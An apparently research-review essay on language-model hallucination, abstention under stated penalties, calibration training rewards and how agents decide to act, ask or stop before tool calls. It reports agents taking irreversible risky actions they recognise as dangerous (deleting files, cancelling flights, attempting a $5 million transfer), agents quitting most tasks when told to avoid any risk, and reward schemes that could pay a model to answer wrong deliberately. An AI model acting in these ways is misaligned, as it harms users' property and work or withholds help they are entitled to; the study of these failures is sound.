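Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the language model is calibrated in a fairly weak sense and there are many more ways to be wrong than right, the rate at which it generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier does badly on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because no pattern separates the true ones from the false ones. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the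 training data estimates how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers who want good benchmark results have little reason to do this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

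*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, o4-mini averages 0.206 − 0.768k and GPT-5-mini averages 0.160 − 0.208k, so o4-mini scores higher only if k is less than about 1/12. At k = 1 both averages are negative, and either model would have scored higher by never answering.

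### Stating the penalty in the question

Test designers have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that developers also tell the model about the deduction, in an instruction added to each question that gives the threshold t and the penalty t/(1 − t). (For a threshold of 0.75, the 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Each penalty favours a different amount of guessing, so no single model can be best at every penalty if the penalty is hidden. Stating it makes this possible, because the model can adjust how often it answers.

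In the 2026 version of the rule, abstaining earns t, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 0, 1 and −t/(1 − t), so the two versions reward the same behaviour.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from early 2026. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent.

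| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score at k = 1, no rule stated | Score at k = 1, rule stated | Score at k = 1, rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and the consistency check helped further. Without a stated rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy; Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36. A developer who reports accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes the model more reliable.

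When the rule was stated, the check also raised accuracy slightly at k = 0. That result is weak evidence about abstention, because at k = 0 the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to the proposal. Few users state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated thresholds may still guess too often in ordinary use. Under a single penalty, an invented acronym also loses as many points as a wrong weight limit for a lift, although penalties can differ by question.

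### Whether models follow the stated penalty

The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but they still did not abstain enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises several earlier experiments with similar results. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Wu and colleagues told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but still departed from the score-maximising choices. They did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) also found excessive caution. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident.

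*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on how often models abstained. The study tested ten models from 2025, many of them small or inexpensive, at penalties of up to 100. The prompt stated the points for each outcome but left the model to work out how confident it should be before answering. The models kept answering nearly everything, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

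The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. The table shows average scores for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, across penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + k, so a model that is always wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied by a program |
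|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. Applying the threshold in software helped all ten models, but each would still have done better by abstaining on every question.

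Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. On these questions, much of the loss comes from inaccurate confidence. Qwen3-Next's decisions were close to optimal for its stated confidence, but it still did badly because that confidence was far too high. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives clearer evidence for their conclusion. Most of the models were much better calibrated there, and applying the threshold in software still raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini's average score across all penalties rose from 0.25 to 0.32.

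In the triage test, newer models such as GPT-5.4 followed stated cost ratios closely. The near-total indifference to penalties that Wang and colleagues found may therefore not hold for the strongest current models, which these studies of stated penalties did not test.

### Permission to abstain

A model may abstain more after reading a penalty rule only because abstaining is allowed, not because it is following the rule. Moon separates the two effects by varying the threshold and, independently, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

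The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The table lists the rates for some of these models and for larger ones that Moon tested less thoroughly.

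| Model | No added line, t = 0.5 | No added line, t = 0.9 | Added line, t = 0.5 | Added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

Abstention was already at 93%, so it could not rise much. But it also didn't rise without the added line, and it barely rose in the larger models, where it could have risen much further.

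A model could abstain on 93% of questions at both thresholds and still follow the rule if it estimated that almost every answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. But those estimates would be badly calibrated. When Moon recalibrated the models' assessments of their own answers, about 46% of the answers passed the 0.5 threshold, and 71% of those were correct.

Moon also looked for decisions that no rule-following model could make. If a model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, it should decline at 0.9 any question it declines at 0.75. Without the added line, this pattern failed on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version.

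Other changes in wording affected the abstention rate more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Wording that permitted abstention but gave no threshold led to a rate of 55%.

The failure could come from a poor estimate of p or from not comparing p with t. To test the comparison alone, Moon showed each model a candidate answer, stated its probability of being correct, and asked whether to give it. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some versions used their own assessment of the answer as well as the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate the comparison.

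Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, so both could partly apply a threshold to a number they were given. But the same threshold hardly affected their decisions about their own answers (see the table). For these models, comparing a given number with a threshold and using that threshold when answering seem to be separate skills.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by letting software decide whether to show the answer. Moon tested this by making the model answer every question, then asking it in a new conversation whether each answer was correct. The software reads the probability that the model gives to "correct", recalibrates it using labelled questions, and shows the answer only if the result exceeds t.

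| Threshold | Answers shown, external threshold | Share correct | Score per question | Answers given, added line | Share correct | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (k = 1) | 46% | 71% | 0.18 | 7% | 82% | 0.05 |
| 0.75 (k = 3) | 17% | 82% | 0.05 | 9% | 84% | 0.03 |
| 0.90 (k = 9) | 4% | 89% | 0.01 | 8% | 81% | −0.05 |

These are averages over the 12 versions, with Moon's scores converted to the scale on which abstaining earns 0. The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 it depended on how a few replies per model were graded.

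The gain also depended on having labels from the same kind of question. Moon used two datasets, TriviaQA (general trivia) and PopQA (questions on subjects from famous to obscure). When the recalibration used labels from TriviaQA and the questions came from PopQA, the software showed 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75. It scored worse than abstaining on everything, and 0.28 points per question below the prompt with the added line. With labels from PopQA and questions from TriviaQA, the recalibrated threshold was too cautious, which did less harm. It still beat the prompt at 0.5 and made no clear difference at 0.75.

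A self-assessment of 0.9 can correspond to different accuracy on popular trivia than on questions about obscure people, so a developer, like the hospital in the triage example, needs labels from the cases that users will actually bring. It may not need many. For OLMo 3 at k = 3, an external threshold scored slightly below zero when calibrated on 100 labelled questions and slightly above zero when calibrated on 200.

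### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Pretraining with log loss tends to leave a language model's probabilities fairly well calibrated, but later training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

The damage to calibration is sometimes easy to repair. In all four model families that Moon studied, training on human or artificial preferences made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by making all its probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, removed almost all of the difference in calibration between the models before and after this training.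 AUROC also stayed almost the same, so the training had exaggerated the probabilities without losing the information in them.

Training on correctness alone can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it reports. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed.

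The trained model was 63.0% accurate with a calibration error of 0.37. These figures add up to 1, as they would if the model always stated a confidence near 100%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, and recalibrating it could not help. The model still contained information that could help separate them, because the average probability it gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72.

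Ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration only on tasks the model had not trained on, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, which it had trained on, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model remained overconfident but was right more often. Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is therefore too broad.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

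Damani and colleagues change the reward so that the model has to report its confidence accurately. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the Brier score makes it best to report q = p. The expected reward is then

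$$p-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2=p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, so it gains nothing by giving up accuracy for calibration.

This reward is closely related to penalty scoring. Because y is either 0 or 1, we can expand it to 2qy − q². Like the Brier score itself, it averages over users with different thresholds t. A user relies on the answer if q is at least t, and then gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong, which is the penalty score multiplied by 1 − t. Averaging over evenly spread thresholds and doubling gives

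$$2\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt=2qy-q^2.$$

RLCR therefore trains the model for every penalty at once. But only a tenth of these thresholds are above 0.9, so it gives little weight to users for whom a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as a correct answer is good.

In the table, the figures for "other tasks" are averages over six datasets outside the training data. The separate classifier is a second language model that Damani and colleagues trained with log loss to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

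| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

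RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and the reward mattered more than the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty in writing, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still just 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis, and it wrote fewer than half as many tokens.

The separate classifier was nearly as good on HotpotQA, which supports the view that developers can train for correctness and fit the probabilities afterwards. RLCR's advantage was clearer on the other tasks, and it needs only one model. On mathematics, however, RLCR and the classifier had the same calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that ranking only after extra fine-tuning on worked examples of uncertainty analysis, which cut its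 accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. A user who accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 could easily get more wrong answers on a new kind of question than that threshold implies.

### Why log loss can reward wrong answers

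It would seem natural to use log loss in place of the Brier score, since both are strictly proper. But with log loss, an honest model earns an expected reward of p minus the entropy of the outcome:

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Probability that the best answer is correct | Expected reward with the Brier score | Expected reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
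| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The first row describes a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence in it. Its forecast is perfect, so it scores 0. With log loss, that is better than giving an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right, or any best answer with less than about a 65% chance.

Damani and colleagues show that a bounded proper score avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. To find out how large, write S(q, y) for the score as a loss and λ for the correctness reward. The honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate

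$$\lambda-\big[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\big].$$

The bracket is largest at p = 0, so the expected reward rises over the whole range of p if λ is at least S(0, 1) − S(0, 0). This means a correct answer given with zero confidence must receive at least as much reward as a wrong answer given with zero confidence. For the Brier score, λ must be at least 1, the value in RLCR. With λ = 0.5, a model less than 50% sure would again do better to be wrong on purpose. For log loss, no finite λ is enough, but if the developer limits q to between 0.01 and 0.99, a λ of about 4.6 is enough.

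The condition restricts only the loss on correct answers given with low confidence. The penalty for confident errors can grow without limit. For example, a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one makes it best to report q = p, and gives an honest model

$$p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which always rises with p. A wrong answer costs 1.4 at a confidence of 0.9 and 3.6 at 0.99. A developer who is most worried about confident errors could therefore penalise them much more heavily than RLCR does, without encouraging deliberate mistakes. Very large penalties on rare errors would make training noisier, though.

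*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses log loss and avoids the problem in a different way. The model first gives its answer, then states a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and only the confidence is rewarded. A deliberately wrong answer would make the confidence easier to get right, but training treats the answer as fixed, so the model has no incentive to give one. The method also limits the probabilities to keep the loss finite.

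Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare the confidence rating to a bet, much like those placed by the gambler whose growth rate depends on log loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA and report much better calibration, including on datasets not used in training.

Damani and colleagues warn that training on calibration alone can lead a model to give wrong answers deliberately, and they cite an early version of this work. The warning applies to any method that rewards the answer and the confidence together without separately rewarding correctness. It does not apply directly when the answer is fixed. But both steps use the same model, so training the confidence could still change its answers indirectly. The method also can't improve the answers, whereas RLCR does so while training the confidence.

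### Training for one penalty or several

A developer who knows the penalty can build it into the reward, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy*. According to Moon, the models they trained, each for one penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly.

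This is the strongest evidence here for including the penalty for wrong answers in training, although a model trained at k = 9 abstains too often for users whose penalty is 1.

Such training can also fail altogether. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions and cannot yet tell which ones. At k = 3, answering earns an average of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4, while abstaining earns 0, so training pushes the model to abstain on everything. It then stops producing the answers it could use to learn to tell good ones from bad. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning collapsed to constant abstention. RLCR avoids this because the model always answers, and an honest report never has a negative expected reward.

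Moon tried to teach a single model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow any stated threshold. Each training example paired a question and a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 with the decision that applying the threshold externally would have produced. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen. When trained on four thresholds, it answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, so the share answered fell as the threshold rose, as it should. It scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in the training data, but not at 0.75.

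The model's learned behaviour was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the version trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, it answered more than 93%. The request affected the version trained on four thresholds in the same way. These results come from one training method, and the two-threshold training worked better on a Qwen model of similar size. But a developer who trains a model to abstain should test it with instructions unrelated to abstaining, because an ordinary request about style may make it guess again.

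## Tool calls: acting, asking or stopping when errors cannot be undone

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, edit files or send payments. A wrong tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. But the model produces the call as a short piece of text, which is scored with log loss like any other text.

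Suppose the right call deletes a folder of temporary files, and two models each assign the right folder name a probability of 0.9. The first model assigns the other 0.1 to a folder that doesn't exist, which would only produce an error message. The second assigns it to the folder that holds the only copy of a company's accounts. The log loss on the name is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for both models. If the consequence-weighted loss is 1 for the error message and 10,000 for the lost accounts, and the agent samples each name from the model's probabilities, the expected loss per call is 0.1 for the first model and 1,000 for the second.

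### Execute, ask or stop

An agent that is unsure about a call can ask a person first. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when that is worthwhile. If asking costs 1, an error costs C and the call has a probability p of being right, executing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Executing is at least as cheap as asking when

$$(1-p)\,C\le 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac{1}{C}.$$

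A wrong edit to a document is easy to reverse, so suppose its loss is 4. The agent should then make the edit if p is at least 0.75. A wrong bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, and if its loss is 100, p must be at least 0.99. An agent that is 95% sure of both calls should make the edit and ask about the transfer. This is the same rule as for answering under a penalty of k points, with the loss C equal to k + 1.

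The derivation assumes the person always knows the right call. If the person sometimes approves a wrong one, the agent may do better to stop and leave the task undone. If the person catches nine errors in ten, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1(1 − p)C, compared with a loss of 3 for stopping.

| Cost of an error | Execute | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (reversible) | p of 0.72 or more | p below 0.72 | Never |
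| 100 (irreversible) | p of 0.989 or more | p from 0.80 to 0.989 | p below 0.80 |

Stopping is worthwhile only for the irreversible call, because the errors that get past the person are so expensive.

### More than one step

With C at 100, the rule lets an agent execute fifty independent steps that each have a 0.99 chance of being right, even though all fifty succeed only about 60% of the time. This can be reasonable if each error adds a separate loss of 100, because the expected total loss is 50 × 0.01 × 100 = 50, the same as for asking fifty times. But if one error ruins everything the agent has done so far, C rises as the task goes on, so it may be better to execute an uncertain call at step 2 but ask about an equally uncertain one at step 48.

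The rule also leaves out the information a call can provide. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old reports", and two folders fit the description, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Deletion is permanent and deleting the wrong folder carries a loss of 100, so deleting the likelier folder has an expected loss of 20, while asking has a loss of 1. The agent could instead list the folders' contents first, at a loss of 0.1. We assume the listing points to the right folder 99% of the time. If it points to the likelier folder, the agent deletes that folder with a 0.25% risk of error, and otherwise it asks. This plan has an expected loss of about 0.51, roughly half that of asking straight away, but an agent that compares only deleting with asking would not consider it.

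Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this reasoning to decide when an agent should question its user. Let b be the agent's current belief about what the user wants, b_y its belief after hearing answer y, and V the expected utility of the best action under a given belief. The net value of a question q that costs c is

$$\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b)\;-\;c.$$

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none has a positive value. A language model estimates the beliefs and the likely answers. In tests on four kinds of task, including flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One task mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, a difference that a single confidence threshold can't account for.

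In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study agents that can run checks before committing to an answer. Each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ, such as 0.9. If there are two possibilities and a check settles which is true, the agent should commit without checking only when its probability for one of them exceeds γ. Ding and colleagues state this rule for any number of possibilities, but with three, following it can lower the average reward. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ is 0.6, committing at once earns 0.50 on average, while checking first earns at most 0.48.

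In the reported experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach agents to adjust their checking to their uncertainty, but putting estimated probabilities in the prompt did. For factual questions, those estimates came from recalibrating the model's stated confidence, which cut its calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. These results support fitting the probabilities first and weighing the consequences afterwards, even when a language model does the weighing.

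### Calls that do not help

Many agents also misjudge whether a tool would help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. They ran each model without the tool, required to call it, and free to choose. In one task, the models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs. The table shows four of the models' average factuality scores on this task and the share of cases in which they searched.

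| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither model's use of search varied from case to case. GPT-OSS-120B did well without searching in 150 cases, and in 32% of those, searching made its answer worse. Using a calculator can also lower scores. On a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama scored 0.02 when it called the calculator 97% of the time and 0.14 when Wu and colleagues capped its calls at 20%.

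The last column overstates what a better decision rule could achieve, because it takes the higher of two scores for each case and so includes random variation between the two answers. This probably matters most for GPT-5.5, which gained only 0.01 on average from searching and whose answers varied from run to run.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. One predicted whether a model needed help with a case, usually more accurately than the model's own statement did. When the number of calls was limited, using them on the cases with the highest predicted need usually raised scores, though it lowered Mistral's on the word problems. Predicting whether the tool would improve the answer was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns. An agent has to make this second kind of prediction when it decides whether to run a check before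 deleting something.

### When agents ask for help

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate the case to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to implement its prediction or escalate the case.

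That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. By the formula above, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. Two other models escalated more than half of their cases even as the stated accuracy approached 100%. The prompts in this part of the study gave no information about how bad either an error or asking would be, so no single threshold was correct. But a company that switched between these models could unintentionally send its staff far more or far fewer cases.

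The researchers next told two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the resulting threshold of 0.75.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

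As in the triage experiments, the smaller model made little use of stated costs unless it could reason first. After fine-tuning on worked calculations, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on a dataset it had not trained on. But the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to multiply two numbers and compare the result with 1. Fine-tuning had not taught it to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still right, but at the 4:1 ratio only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct.

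### Recognising a risk and acting on it

An agent may know that an action is dangerous and take it anyway. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 cases from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. In each case, an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether anyone needed them. Nine models dating from 2023 to early 2025 called these actions risky more than 98% of the time when shown a short description of the situation and the action, and 60% to 88% of the time when shown the full record of the agent's steps. When the models had to choose the next action themselves, only 5% to 26% of their choices were fully safe.

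These figures exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed the first two tests. The third test used situations in which earlier agents had already gone wrong, and it counted only actions with the highest safety score. Still, the researchers used the models' knowledge to make their choices safer by having a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, working from an abstract summary. Averaged over eight models, the share of safe choices rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% for a prompt about safety alone.

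Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tried a simpler remedy on ToolEmu's 144 scenarios. They told 12 models to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Average safety rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23. Merely telling the models they could quit raised average safety by 0.17.

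Quitting reduced helpfulness so little because the scenarios leave out details that an agent needs to act safely, and the models weren't very helpful on them to begin with. On ordinary work, the same instruction could make an agent much less helpful. Almost any action could conceivably have a bad consequence, so an agent that followed the instruction literally would apply a threshold near 1 to a document edit as well as to a bank transfer.

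*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing recipient, so the agent should carry out one and decline or query the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. Of 17 models available by May 2026, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly carried out 81% of the tasks they should do, and correctly declined or queried 59% of those they should not.

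The stakes made almost no difference to how often the models held back. When a task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the models refused or asked a question in 63% of responses to the flawed version, compared with 62% when the task only asked for information. A model that applied the rule for executing or asking should have been more cautious with tasks that would change something, although Liu and colleagues did not state a loss for any error.

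Agents sometimes recognised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a low balance in the simulated account stopped them. In tasks whose flaw emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Asking for clarification after cancelling a flight can't restore it, so a developer has to make the agent check before the first irreversible call.

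### Accurate warnings that make outcomes worse

A developer might instead add a monitor that predicts failures and interrupts the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict failures. It separated failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

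| Agent | Task | Success without the critic | Best result with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Questions (HotPotQA) | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Questions (HotPotQA) | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Questions (HotPotQA) | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Simulated household chores | 5.8% | 8.6% |

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. Let f be the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that it rescues and d the share of successful runs that it derails. The success rate changes by

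$$f\,r-(1-f)\,d,$$

which is positive only if f is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on the household chores, Qwen failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold is therefore about 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The full test gave a gain of 2.8. With so few successes in the pilot, the estimate of d is rough.

Better predictions would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Most of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it.

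The formula gives rescues and derailments equal weight, which is wrong when some failures are irreversible. If the failures the critic prevents are 25 times as harmful as those it causes, the threshold falls to d/(25r + d), or about 16% with the pilot's figures. A critic that lowers an agent's success rate may therefore still be worth using to check calls to a payment system.

A monitor can also get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A monitor that detects only whether a task is hard has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task, so its alarm is no reason to start again. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the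 same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

### Where to put the cost of a call

Tool calls are well suited to thresholds applied outside the model. A developer usually knows which tools an agent has and which of their effects can be undone, so ordinary software can assign a loss to a wrong call. To decide whether to hold the call back, the software also needs a probability that the call is right, which could come from the agent, a second model or a separate predictor such as Scientist AI.

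In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a gate. For each call, it multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the estimated harm. It then executes the call, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox or sends it to a person, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The table compares several rules with the same computing budget on simulated tasks of 20 actions each.

| How the gate chooses which calls to check | Tasks with a harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
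|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure only | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Probability × harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk limit for the whole task | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Taking harm into account halved the number of tasks with a harmful error, but only when the gate could also match the check to the type of action. The risk limit backfired in fifty-step tasks, where errors accumulate, because once an agent had reached the limit, the gate used its checks on low-risk calls late in the task. These results depend on assumed figures, such as human approval removing 96% of errors, so the simulation can rank the rules but can't show how well they would work in practice.

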